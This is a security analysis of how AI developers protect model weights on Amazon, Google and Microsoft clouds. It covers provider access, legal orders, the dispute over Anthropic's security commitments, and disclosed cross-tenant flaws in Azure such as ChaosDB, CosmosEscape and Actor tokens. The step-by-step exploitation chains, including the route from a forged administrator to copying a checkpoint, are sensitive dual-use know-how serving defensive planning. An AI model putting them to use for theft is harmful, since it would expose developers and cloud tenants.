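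A developer can avoid most support access to weights by treating inference servers as disposable. If one fails, the pipeline deletes it and starts another, and the provider can examine the empty host. A training cluster is harder to replace, and a fault in its fast network may show up only while all the machines are running. The developer can save a checkpoint, stop the job, clear the accelerators' memory and run a test program with random numbers in place of weights. The provider's engineers can then investigate the live cluster while the weights are not loaded. This may take several hours of expensive training time, so the developer should decide in advance who may approve access while the weights are still loaded.

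### Supervisors who couldn't judge the work

An approval system also needs someone who can tell what the engineer is doing. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The department's rules kept foreign engineers from handling its sensitive data directly, so the engineers worked through "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer described the job and supplied the commands, and the escort entered them into the government system.

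ProPublica found that many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. One escort said they trusted that the engineers' work wasn't malicious but had no real way to tell. Microsoft said that escorts received training, that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data, and that it had other safeguards, including internal reviews of requests. ProPublica didn't show that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

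Within days, Microsoft said engineers in China would no longer provide technical help for the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica then reported Microsoft had also used foreign engineers on cloud systems for other departments, including Justice and Treasury. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an outside audit, and in December 2025 Congress banned access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in that year's defence act.

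These changes apply to the Defense Department. They don't guarantee where Microsoft's engineers are located for a developer renting ordinary Azure machines, so the developer should ask Microsoft. It should also consider whether its own Lockbox approver could supervise an engineer any better than an escort could. The approver sees who wants access and a four-line explanation of why, but can approve the request without understanding every command that follows. It's safer to remove the weights before the engineer gets access.

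### AWS's claim of no operator access

AWS says its operators cannot get into a customer's virtual machine. It bases this claim on the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its current virtual machines. In an older design, the hypervisor's host ran a full operating system, and administrators could log in to manage storage and networking. Nitro moves those jobs to separate cards with their own processors and leaves a small hypervisor that mostly divides up memory and processor time. The host has no login, so operators manage it through a limited set of commands that require authorisation and are logged. AWS says none of these commands can read a customer's memory.

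A promise that staff have no command for reading customer content is stronger than a promise that they will ask for approval first, because an employee can't misuse a command that doesn't exist. AWS states in its service terms that its personnel have no technical means of reading customer content on Nitro machines or on the encrypted disks attached to them. It also makes this claim for machines with accelerators, where the weights are.

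AWS also hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. NCC Group examined claims that employees can't log in to the hosts, that the management commands can't reach customer content and always leave a log entry, and that hosts run only signed software from an authorised deployment service. In its report, published in 2023, it found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims. The reviewers assessed the architecture using AWS's documentation and discussions with its engineers, so the report can't establish that every host in every data centre matches the design today, or that the code has no mistakes.

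The claim also covers less of the segment than a developer might assume. S3 is a separate service, and under server-side encryption it handles the weights in readable form. Nitro doesn't protect the checkpoint from an administrator in the developer's own account. AWS also writes and signs the software that Nitro hosts accept. If the system works as described, one employee can't install a hypervisor that copies memory, but the company could decide to build one, and enough colluding employees might get one approved.

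The review's claims are mainly about logins, commands and software, so physical tampering needs to be considered separately. Nitro encrypts the main memory of many of its machines, which makes the memory chips harder to read directly. The weights are still readable in the accelerators, which is a problem for confidential computing.

Even with these limits, Nitro probably protects a weight segment from a single dishonest operator better than an approval product does. The developer should use Nitro for the servers and encrypt checkpoints before they reach S3. Azure and Google Cloud have their own restrictions on host access, and the developer should ask them for an equivalent written commitment and any outside review of it.

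### When a government asks the provider

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data in its control, even if the data is in another country. Putting the example checkpoint in a Frankfurt data centre would not, by itself, keep it from a US court, and the data centre would also be subject to German law. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had not happened.

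Providers say they review such orders, challenge some and try to redirect governments to the customer. But if a court forbids disclosure, the customer may never hear about the order. Both Lockbox and Access Transparency have exceptions for this. Key Access Justifications might indirectly reveal a government request, but only if Google labels it as one.

If the developer encrypted the checkpoint before upload and keeps the root key elsewhere, the government has to get the key from the developer, who can then object in court. A running inference server is harder to protect, because the provider might be able to capture its memory by altering its own software. It is unsettled how far a US court can force a company to build such a tool. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way in.

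A government could also ask informally, or recruit an employee without telling the company. No transparency product would reveal a recruit who used only their normal permissions.

### The argument that Anthropic broke its promise

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka began a dispute about whether a developer can claim to keep out corporate spies while renting from companies that might employ them. More than wording was at stake, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. If Anthropic's security fell short of the policy, it was deploying models it had promised to hold back.

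*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to resist corporate espionage teams, which made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The policy did exclude about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop attacks using unknown flaws. Habryka thought this exclusion didn't apply to the cloud companies, because a company with physical access to the server wouldn't need a novel attack, and because a list that included the big cloud companies would soon exceed ten.

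Habryka next assumed that an executive could get a team to the machines, since Claude's weights were in ordinary data centres. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras there or access logs it could trust. Even if it had them, he argued, the provider could edit the logs, or quietly direct a new server's traffic to a machine other than the one Anthropic thought it was using. He inferred all of this from public information. Replying for Anthropic, Jason Clinton added that he couldn't discuss specific partners, so outsiders can't check whether the company has negotiated better terms.

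The last premise was that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running server. Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which describes what a data centre would need to prevent this. Most of those measures weren't standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's providers hadn't adopted them all. This seems to me the best supported of his technical claims, though his phrase "without too much difficulty" may understate the difficulty. Nitro would at least stop the team from just logging in.

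Holden Karnofsky replied for Anthropic that the May 2025 amendment put the scenario out of scope. He read "insider" broadly to mean someone with authorised access, which could include a partner's staff. He also doubted that cloud executives would approve such a theft while AI's abilities are anywhere near their present level.

Habryka and Karnofsky still disagreed about who counted as an insider, and whether the exclusion covered the 50 to 100 people Habryka had expected or 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to weights, and that insiders within the company would outnumber those outside it. He had taken the policy's phrase "access to systems that process model weights" to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy used the word "systems".

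Under Karnofsky's narrower meaning, fewer people count as sophisticated insiders, but the case that Anthropic kept its promise is weaker. A data-centre executive with no authorisation to touch the weights is no longer a sophisticated insider, so a team working for that executive looks like the corporate espionage that Anthropic had promised to resist. Under the broader meaning, Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise never covered the companies with the easiest access. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines would still find it quite hard to get the weights out, though he wasn't confident.

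Anthropic's explanation of the amendment favours Habryka on the wording. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic justifies the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. That phrase describes Anthropic's staff more naturally than the workforce of three hyperscalers. The same entry supports Karnofsky on the risk. ASL-3 mainly addressed the risk of large numbers of people getting an unguarded model that could help with weapons, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a way around the model's safeguards than through stolen weights. A cloud company that secretly took the weights would presumably not release them to the public.

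### What the policy promises now

Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major compute providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the ambiguity remained. In its risk report that month, Anthropic still counted corporate espionage among the threats its ASL-3 programme addresses, excluded sophisticated insiders, and defined them by access to systems that process weights. The August report kept the same scope.

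Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It doesn't mention cloud providers or define an insider. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but as an industry-wide goal that Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. It also says that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft both develop models and rent out computers, so under such a regime a developer might stop counting them as threats even if the machines hadn't changed.

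The risk report describes the storage control on Anthropic's list as "cloud-native policy enforcement", which means that the provider's software enforces it. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August version. Nothing public shows that the weights are safe from a determined provider, though Anthropic may have good protections that it doesn't want to publish. A developer who copies Anthropic's list shouldn't assume that their own weights would be safe from the provider.

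### What holds a provider back

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and all sell access to Claude while developing models of their own. They would lose money on their investments if they ruined Anthropic, and they already earn money from Claude's weights without stealing them. Microsoft has even less reason to steal from OpenAI, because their agreement gives it rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. A competitor might still want to study a rival's architecture or training methods, which it could do without ever offering the stolen model to customers.

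Habryka guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of the theft. If his 6 percent estimate of an attempt stayed the same each year, the chance of at least one attempt over five years would be about 27 percent, so 6 percent understates the risk for a developer planning a long stay in the cloud.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on getting caught. Suppose a stolen model would add $30 billion to a company's value, and exposure would destroy $600 billion as customers left its cloud. The theft pays, for shareholders, only if

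chance of exposure < 30 ÷ 600 = 5 percent.

An executive would be even more cautious, since they would get a small part of the gain and might go to prison. These figures are invented, but a company-wide plot would make commercial sense only if the loss were much smaller or the secret much safer. A lone thief is more plausible than an executive's team, because an employee who steals for a foreign government or a new employer doesn't care about the provider's share price.

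Providers sometimes miss thieves among their own staff. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account in 2022, and Google didn't discover the uploads until late 2023. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Google had good reason to watch these files, since the secrets were its own. A customer's weights would be much larger and harder to copy unnoticed, but the customer would depend on Google's monitoring to catch someone copying them from a host.

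US law punishes trade-secret theft with up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if it benefits a foreign government, and lets the owner sue for damages. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the secret, so a well-documented weight segment also strengthens a later lawsuit. But the developer has to learn of the theft first, and much of the evidence would be in the provider's logs.

Standard cloud contracts protect a developer less than criminal law does. AWS's default customer agreement limits its liability to roughly what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, which could be far less than a frontier model is worth. A large developer can negotiate, and should ask for unlimited liability if the provider's staff deliberately take weights, a separation between the cloud business and the provider's own model teams, and an outside auditor with access to the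 host and building logs. It should also ask the provider to keep those logs for several years, because the first sign of a theft may be a rival model that behaves suspiciously like the developer's.

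## ChaosDB and CosmosEscape: two flaws in one Azure database service

An outsider who finds a mistake in a hyperscaler's software may gain as much access as one of the company's own engineers. A mistake that lets one tenant reach another tenant's data or permissions is called a cross-tenant flaw. The security company Wiz has found two in Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service. It reported ChaosDB in August 2021 and CosmosEscape in November 2025.

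In both cases, researchers with an ordinary Azure account started from their own database and found a way to get other customers' primary keys. A primary key in Cosmos DB is the password to a whole database account, and anyone who has it can read, change or delete everything inside. Each account has a secondary key with the same powers. Neither key encrypts anything, unlike the root keys and data keys that protect a checkpoint.

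### ChaosDB: from a notebook to other customers' keys

In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter notebooks to Cosmos DB. A notebook is a web page where a user writes code, runs it and sees the results alongside. Each notebook ran in a container, which is meant to keep a program apart from everything else on the same machine. Customers were supposed to run their own code there, so other customers' safety depended on the container. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes four failures in a row:

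1. Some customer code ran as root, the all-powerful administrator of a Linux system. Python code ran under a restricted user, as Microsoft apparently intended. But each language had its own host process, and the one for C# ran as root, so anyone who wrote in C# controlled the whole container.
2. The firewall rules were inside the container. They blocked an internal network and two Azure services that give a machine information about itself. Root can delete such rules, and the researchers did.
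3. A host service handed over too many secrets. The service, WireServer, supplies Azure's virtual machines with settings for their add-on programs, and the certificates to decrypt them. It treated the researchers' request as coming from the Windows machine underneath the container, which belonged to Microsoft. They expected one certificate and its private key, and received 25 certificates, all with private keys.
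4. Those certificates opened other customers' accounts. One let the researchers sign in to the software that managed the regional cluster, which listed more than 500 Cosmos DB accounts. The list included their primary keys in encrypted form, and another of the 25 certificates decrypted them.

The researchers then found they no longer needed the notebook. They scanned Microsoft's network and found more than 100 management endpoints that anyone on the internet could reach. The certificate they had used on the first cluster also worked on endpoints in other regions.

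A firewall outside the container, where Wiz recommends putting it, would have stopped the attack chain at the second step. Even without one, certificates with narrower access would have limited the damage. Only Microsoft, not its customers, could have made either change.

Customers who never used notebooks could also be at risk. Wiz's *ChaosDB* announcement explains that from February 2021 Microsoft turned the feature on for every new account, and turned it off if the customer hadn't used it within three days. An intruder who took a primary key during those three days could keep using it afterwards.

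### What Microsoft told customers in 2021

Microsoft disabled the notebook feature within 48 hours of Wiz's report and paid Wiz a $40,000 reward. It confirmed that the flaw had affected several thousand customers, and in late August it notified more than 30 percent of all Cosmos DB customers. Wiz's *ChaosDB* website reproduces the notice, in which Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone except the researcher had obtained the customer's primary key. Microsoft also said it did not know of any data being accessed through the flaw.

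Wiz thought more customers were exposed than Microsoft had notified. It said Microsoft notified only those affected during the research, which lasted about a week, although the flaw had been exploitable for months. Wiz said it did not know whether anyone had exploited it.

A customer would have struggled to settle this from its own records. Microsoft acknowledges that the logs can show when someone used an account key and from what address, but can't reliably identify the user, because every program with the key looks alike. The logs include these details only if the customer has turned on diagnostic logging. Microsoft's finding is reasonable evidence that nobody exploited the flaw on a large scale, but a careful thief who took a few keys might have gone unnoticed.

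Microsoft therefore advised customers to replace their primary keys. CERT-EU's *Microsoft* (2021), an advisory from the security team that serves the EU's institutions, repeated this advice and recommended reviewing all past activity in the accounts. Replacing a key breaks any program still using the old one. But ChaosDB had exposed only primary keys, so a customer could first move its programs to the secondary key and then replace the primary one.

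### CosmosEscape: one key for every account

Customers can query Cosmos DB in several languages, including Gremlin, which is for data about connections, such as who is friends with whom. Cosmos DB translated Gremlin queries into .NET program code and ran that code under restrictions. According to Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, the restrictions didn't sufficiently account for reflection, a .NET feature that lets a running program find and call other code. By sending specially written queries to their own database, Wiz's researchers could run any program on Microsoft's server.

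The server was part of the DB Gateway, which runs queries for many customers. Their data was on other machines. To reach a customer's data, the gateway signed in with the account's primary key, as the customer's own programs would. The gateway therefore needed to get the primary key of any account it served, and it used a signing key to do this.

Microsoft's signing key worked for every customer, region and query language in the service, through endpoints open to the internet. Wiz named it the Cosmos Master Key.

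An intruder would also need to know which account to open. The signing key gave access to the Config Store, a directory of the Cosmos DB accounts in each region that listed each account's name, network settings and owner's tenant number. The directory was a Cosmos DB database, so the intruder could search it for one company's tenant number and then fetch the primary keys to that company's accounts.

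Four years after ChaosDB, Cosmos DB still had a shared component that ran customers' code and held credentials for other customers. To exploit ChaosDB, the researchers had to find a certificate and decrypt keys cluster by cluster, whereas CosmosEscape required only one key, which could have opened Microsoft's own databases too. Wiz lists Entra ID, Teams and Copilot among the Microsoft services that keep data in Cosmos DB.

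### Why network isolation didn't help

If a developer has set its Cosmos DB account to accept only requests through a private endpoint, the service should reject a thief who connects from elsewhere with a stolen primary key.

The Cosmos DB gateway looks up an account's network rules in the Config Store and rejects requests that break them. An intruder who can run programs on the gateway is already past this check and can reach private databases directly. Wiz also had write access to the Config Store, which suggested that an intruder might be able to change a customer's network settings there, though Wiz doesn't describe doing so.

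The developer's settings could all have been correct, and a test from outside would have shown the account refusing public connections as it should.

### A two-day fix and an eight-month repair

| | ChaosDB | CosmosEscape |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz reports it to Microsoft | 12 August 2021 | 20 November 2025 |
| Microsoft closes the way in | By 14 August 2021 | 22 November 2025 |
| Microsoft deals with the exposed credentials | Some revoked by 16 August 2021 | New design in all regions by July 2026 |
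| The public learns of it | Late August 2021 | 30 July 2026 |
| What customers had to do | Replace their primary keys | Nothing, according to Microsoft |

The CosmosEscape hot fix blocked the Gremlin queries but left the signing key in use. Microsoft didn't finish removing the key until July 2026, because the gateway relied on it to serve ordinary requests. Microsoft had to change how the parts of Cosmos DB authenticate to one another while it and tens of thousands of customers kept using the service. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) reports complaints about the delay and the reply that nobody can safely rebuild such a service overnight.

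The reply is fair, but the delay left about eight months in which anyone who found another way onto the gateway might have been able to use the signing key. Microsoft ran extensive penetration tests for similar openings and found none. Customers couldn't take precautions because Wiz and Microsoft kept the flaw secret until the repair was complete, though telling customers earlier would also have told attackers where to look.

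Microsoft's statement on CosmosEscape is firmer than the one on ChaosDB. Microsoft said it had reviewed access logs extensively and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests, and that "no customer data was accessed". But as InfoQ points out, neither company has said when the vulnerable software went into service or what period the logs covered. If the flaw was open for three years and Microsoft kept one year of logs, the review could not have ruled out a theft in the first two years. Microsoft published its own security advisory for ChaosDB but not for CosmosEscape.

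A primary key stolen before November 2025 might also still work, unless Microsoft replaced the keys during the repair. Neither company says whether Microsoft did. A developer with only a few Cosmos DB accounts should probably replace its keys anyway.

### How far to trust Wiz's account

Nearly all the technical detail about both flaws comes from Wiz, which sells products for finding security problems in clouds. Alphabet, whose Google Cloud competes with Azure, completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz in March 2026 (SecurityWeek, *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes*, 2026). By then, Wiz had reported CosmosEscape to Microsoft but had not yet published it. Wiz was still independent when it published ChaosDB.

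The ownership gives Wiz a reason to exaggerate a flaw in Azure, but little opportunity to invent one. Microsoft confirmed and repaired both flaws, and thanked Wiz for reporting the second. Its statement on CosmosEscape mentions changes to authentication between services, which fits Wiz's description of the signing key but doesn't confirm that the key could open every account. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two outside researchers who considered the flaw serious, one of whom cautioned that similar discoveries turn up periodically across cloud services.

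Relying on Wiz's reports could skew a comparison of the three hyperscalers. Wiz belongs to Google, so it may find or publicise fewer flaws in Google Cloud than in Azure, even if each report it publishes is accurate.

### Which controls would have held

After Wiz published CosmosEscape, a Cosmos DB customer quoted by InfoQ wrote that there was "nothing we could have done differently to prevent this". Customers could not have prevented the flaw itself, but they could have limited what a thief would get by exploiting it.

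| Control | ChaosDB | CosmosEscape |
|---|---|---|
| Private endpoints, with all public access off | Held for the database | Failed |
| Customer-managed keys | Failed | Failed |
| Disabled account keys | Probably held, where available | Unknown |
| Client-side encryption | Held for the encrypted fields | Held for the encrypted fields, if the root key was safe |

These verdicts come from how each control works and what the researchers could access. Nobody has published a test of all four against either flaw.

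**Private endpoints.** During ChaosDB, an intruder could take the primary key to an isolated account but could not use it to connect. Microsoft told customers that accounts with a firewall or virtual network had this extra protection. Wiz's *ChaosDB* advice for customers counters that most accounts made exceptions for Azure's own services, which weakened the protection in practice. One common exception accepted connections from any Azure data centre, including from machines an intruder could rent there. Only accounts that relied entirely on private endpoints were closed to other tenants. Even then, data copied into a notebook could have been exposed, because the researchers had obtained passwords to the separate storage accounts where customers saved their notebooks. Private endpoints failed against CosmosEscape because the intruder controlled the gateway.

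**Customer-managed keys** would not have protected the data from a thief with a primary key. According to Microsoft's *Configure customer-managed keys for your Azure Cosmos DB account*, Cosmos DB unwraps the encryption key itself, as Azure Storage does, so a request with a stolen primary key returns readable data like any other request.

A customer who learned of the theft could revoke the encryption key, after which the only operation left is deleting the account. But in both cases the public learned of the flaw after Microsoft had blocked the attack route. Using a customer-managed key for Cosmos DB also weakens network security, because the key vault that holds it can't be limited to private endpoints. The vault has to allow either public access or an exception for trusted Microsoft services.

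**Disabled account keys.** A customer can set Cosmos DB to reject primary and secondary keys, so that every program has to sign in through Entra ID with its own permissions. Microsoft (2026) recommends this, and the option already existed when Wiz found ChaosDB. Disabling the keys would probably have stopped a thief from using a stolen primary key, because the service rejects any request that uses one. However, Microsoft supports the setting only for accounts that use its main query interface, NoSQL, which was called Core (SQL) in 2021. Customers using the MongoDB, Cassandra or Gremlin interfaces couldn't have turned their keys off.

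Whether disabling account keys would have protected customers against CosmosEscape depends on details that neither Wiz nor Microsoft has published. It would have worked if the databases themselves rejected the keys. But the gateway reached customers' data with those same keys, so it may have had a way to use them, or something equivalent, even when the customer had turned them off. An intruder might also have been able to rewrite the setting. Disabling account keys is still worthwhile because it protects against the far more common problem of a key leaking from a customer's own code, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to stop an intruder inside the service.

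**Client-side encryption** is the only one of the four that would have kept data unreadable in both cases. Microsoft's *Use client-side encryption with Always Encrypted for Azure Cosmos DB* describes a version that encrypts chosen fields in a record. An intruder with every credential in Cosmos DB would have found ciphertext in those fields.

The feature is awkward to use. It works only with the NoSQL interface, and the customer has to choose which fields to encrypt when creating a container (a collection of records). Programs can search an encrypted field only for exact matches, and only if equal values always encrypt to the same ciphertext. That lets an observer see which records share a value. A reader of Microsoft's February 2026 post also reported that managing the encryption keys still required an account key, so the feature may not work with account keys disabled. A developer with a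 few sensitive fields could avoid these limits by encrypting them in its own code before storing them.

Encryption wouldn't have stopped an intruder from deleting records or replacing a new encrypted value with an older one. This matters if other systems act on what the database contains.

### What a weight segment keeps in a database

Developers don't normally keep checkpoints in Cosmos DB. Its main interface limits a record to 2 megabytes, so the 2-terabyte example checkpoint would fill about a million records. Checkpoints belong in object storage, which on Azure is Blob Storage. Neither flaw was in that service.

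But a weight segment needs many small records, and a developer might well put those in Cosmos DB. They could include the location of each of the checkpoint's 500 shards, which server images are approved, or the passwords that programs use. A storage password of a few hundred bytes at most may give access to the whole checkpoint. The segment's programs should therefore sign in with provider-issued identities wherever possible, and any remaining secrets should be kept out of the database. The database can hold the shards' wrapped data keys, since they are useless without the root key.

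Write access could be more dangerous than read access. In the earlier evaluation example, an engineer approves a request and the pipeline starts an inference server from an approved image. If the pipeline looked up that image in Cosmos DB, an intruder could change the record to name their own image, and the pipeline would start it with permission to read the checkpoint. The intruder's code could then read the weights, but the intruder would still have to get them past the limit on outgoing data.

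To prevent this, the approver's software can sign each approval with a private key kept outside the database. The pipeline checks the signature before it starts anything, and rejects approvals that have expired or already been used. An intruder could then cause an outage by deleting approvals, but couldn't forge them.

Even a segment with no Cosmos DB account depends indirectly on the service, because Entra ID keeps some of its data there. Entra ID decides who may sign in to the segment and which programs may use the root key in an Azure key vault. Wiz says Entra ID's databases were potentially accessible through CosmosEscape, but doesn't say what they contained or whether changing that data would have let an intruder sign in as someone else. If that was possible, client-side encryption with a root key in Azure could have failed too, because the key vault would have accepted the impostor.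 A key manager outside Azure avoids this only if it also identifies the developer's servers without relying on Entra ID.

Blob Storage, like Cosmos DB, decrypts customers' data and enforces their network rules itself, so a comparable flaw there would probably defeat customer-managed keys and private endpoints, but not encryption before upload. The risk of such a flaw seems a better reason to encrypt before upload than the risk of a dishonest employee, because researchers have demonstrated two such flaws in Cosmos DB.

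Some of the engineers quoted by InfoQ questioned whether to rely on a hyperscaler at all. One answered that software that companies run on their own premises has just as many bugs, and that most companies are slower to patch it. Another replied that a company's own servers usually don't expose their management software to the internet or share it with strangers. For a developer whose weights would interest a government, this last point is a reason to use as few shared services as possible.

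InfoQ also suggests asking, for any shared service, where the provider keeps a credential that works across tenants and what it would take to remove it. A developer should ask its provider this about object storage, the key service and the sign-in system. The provider may refuse to answer in detail, but a large customer can at least ask for a written statement of whether such a credential exists and who or what can use it.

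## Flaws in identity and management services, and what the record shows

A credential that works for every customer does the most damage in the sign-in system, because the provider's other services rely on that system to identify who is making a request. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant would let him act as an administrator in almost any other organisation's Entra ID directory.

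### Actor tokens

A token is a temporary digital pass that a program presents instead of a password. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains how Microsoft's email service, Exchange, used tokens to call other Microsoft services on a user's behalf. Exchange requested an "Actor token", valid for 24 hours, and put it inside a second token that named the user. The second token had no signature, so anyone holding an Actor token could name any user in it.

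This was already risky within one tenant, and it became a cross-tenant flaw because Azure AD Graph, an old programming interface to the directory, didn't check that both tokens came from the same tenant. Mollema changed the tenant number in the second token and expected the interface to reject it, but he got only an error that the user didn't exist. When he entered the number of a real user in another of his test tenants, the interface returned that tenant's data.

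An intruder needed the victim's tenant number, which is public, and the internal number of one user. Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, so guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a quicker way, because when a company invites an outsider into its directory, the guest's record includes the user number of their home account. An intruder could read the guests' numbers in one tenant, use them to enter the guests' home tenants, and repeat the process there. Mollema thought an intruder with one Actor token could have gathered enough information within minutes to compromise most tenants in the world, though he tested the steps only on his own tenants.

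Conditional Access, which lets a customer require a second factor or a company device, didn't apply to these tokens. Issuing one created no log entry, and Azure AD Graph didn't log reads, so an intruder could have listed a company's users, administrators and access rules without leaving a trace. But changes usually left an entry in the victim's audit log, under the name of the impersonated administrator.

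Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft's official record, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 10 out of 10. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55241 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. It probably didn't affect the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments, which have their own signing keys, but Mollema couldn't test them.

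### From a forged administrator to the checkpoint

Suppose a weight segment on Azure has its own Entra tenant, with six users and no guests. A separate directory keeps out an intruder who has taken over the corporate one, but here the intruder could have started from any tenant. The small number of users would only have made a valid user number harder to guess. The rest of the route would have been:

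1. The intruder poses as an ordinary user, lists the Global Administrators, and then poses as one of them.
2. They create a new account, make it a Global Administrator and sign in with it normally. Conditional Access does apply to this sign-in, but a Global Administrator can change its rules first.
3. They take control of the segment's subscription and make themselves its owner, as Storm-0501 did.
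4. They loosen the storage account's network settings and copy the checkpoint, or run commands on an inference server.

Policies set on a management group would not have stopped the intruder for long, because the takeover in step 3 covers the whole tenant, including its management groups. An alarm on the Entra audit log for new Global Administrators and subscription takeovers offered the best chance of catching the intruder. The security company Sysdig warns that such a takeover doesn't appear as an ordinary owner in the subscription's list of roles, where an administrator would probably look first.

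An outside key would have protected the stored checkpoint only under some conditions.

| How the developer encrypts the checkpoint | Would the stored copy have been safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side, with the root key anywhere | No | The storage service decrypts files for the new owner, and an outside key manager would approve its requests as usual |
| Client-side, root key in Azure Key Vault | No | The owner of the subscription can grant themselves use of the key |
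| Client-side, root key in Managed HSM | Probably not | The HSM has its own roles but relies on Entra ID to identify who is signing in |
| Client-side, root key outside Azure, sign-in through Entra ID | No | The key manager would accept the impostor |
| Client-side, root key outside Azure, separate sign-in | Yes | The intruder gets only ciphertext |

The first row has an exception for an archived checkpoint whose outside key the developer keeps disconnected.

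Even in the last row, the intruder could have used Run Command to copy the weights from the memory of a running inference server, where they are readable. On a server built without Azure's agents, the intruder would probably have had to restart the machine, which clears the memory, and the key manager could then have refused to release the keys again.

A segment on AWS or Google Cloud could have been exposed too. Many companies let staff sign in to those clouds with their Entra ID accounts, and Mollema points out that an attacker impersonating an administrator could have entered any outside application connected to the victim's tenant. A developer that rents from several providers should check whether one directory controls access to all of them.

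### Key vaults linked to a shared gateway

Logic Apps is an Azure service for automating routine jobs, such as posting a chat message when an alarm goes off. To use another service, a Logic App needs an API Connection, which stores that service's credentials. Requests go through a gateway that many customers share. The gateway swaps the caller's token for the stored credentials and passes the request on.

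Azure Resource Manager, the main entry point to Azure's control plane, could also call this gateway with rights to every customer's connections. In *Azure's Weakest Link*, Gulbrandsrud (2025) describes how he exploited this while working at the Norwegian security company Binary Security. He sent Resource Manager a request about his own connection, with a path that the gateway would resolve to someone else's. Resource Manager forwarded the request with its own broad rights, and the gateway returned a secret from a key vault in a different tenant.

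The flaw exposed an Azure key vault, database or outside service only if the victim had already created an API Connection to it and the intruder knew that connection's ID. The intruder could then do whatever the connection's permissions allowed. The IDs aren't secret, and Gulbrandsrud notes that they turn up in build logs and on public forums.

Microsoft put a fix in place about a week after Gulbrandsrud's report in April 2025. The fix filtered out suspicious paths but apparently left Resource Manager's rights unchanged. In October 2026 he published several more ways to reach other customers' connections (Gulbrandsrud, 2026). The filter covered only one function, and he found three undocumented functions alongside it that had no filter. One of them let him write to a database in another tenant. After Microsoft blocked all three, he found another way in through the steps Logic Apps use to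 create connections. The flaws in this second report earned him $200,000.

A weight segment can avoid this risk with a policy that forbids API Connections. Restricting a vault to private endpoints would probably also have kept the shared gateway from reaching it.

Azure Automation, which runs customers' maintenance scripts, had a related problem. Witts (2026) explains in *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* that one part of the service set how strictly a request was checked, and another part carried it out. Only the first part was case-sensitive, so a request with altered capitalization could skip the strict check and still work. An intruder could then get a token for the identity of another tenant's automation account, which often has access to key vaults, storage and virtual machines.

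Identities issued by the provider are still safer than stored passwords, but the developer has to trust every service that can request a token for those identities. Private networking would have helped in this case, because the attack required the account's public endpoint, which Azure creates by default. Shay Shavit of Microsoft found the flaw in 2025, but the technical details did not become public until August 2026.

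### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

Nobody has reported an attack that used the Actor token, API Connections or Automation flaws. In 2023, however, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged Microsoft tokens and used them to read other people's email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account and links the group to China.

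Microsoft's sign-in systems sign each token with a private key, and other services check the signature. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The responsible teams received no alert that an old key was still active.

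A consumer key should not have opened business accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing the consumer and business keys through one shared service, but it hadn't properly updated the software that programs used to tell them apart, so Exchange Online accepted tokens for business accounts signed with the consumer key. Here and in the Actor token flaw, Microsoft's software accepted a genuine signature without checking whose accounts it was valid for.

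With the key, the group could have entered essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. It entered 503 personal accounts and accounts at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The department was the first to notice, on 15 June 2023, when its security team saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day, an alarm the team had built on a log of mailbox access went off. At the time, Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service.

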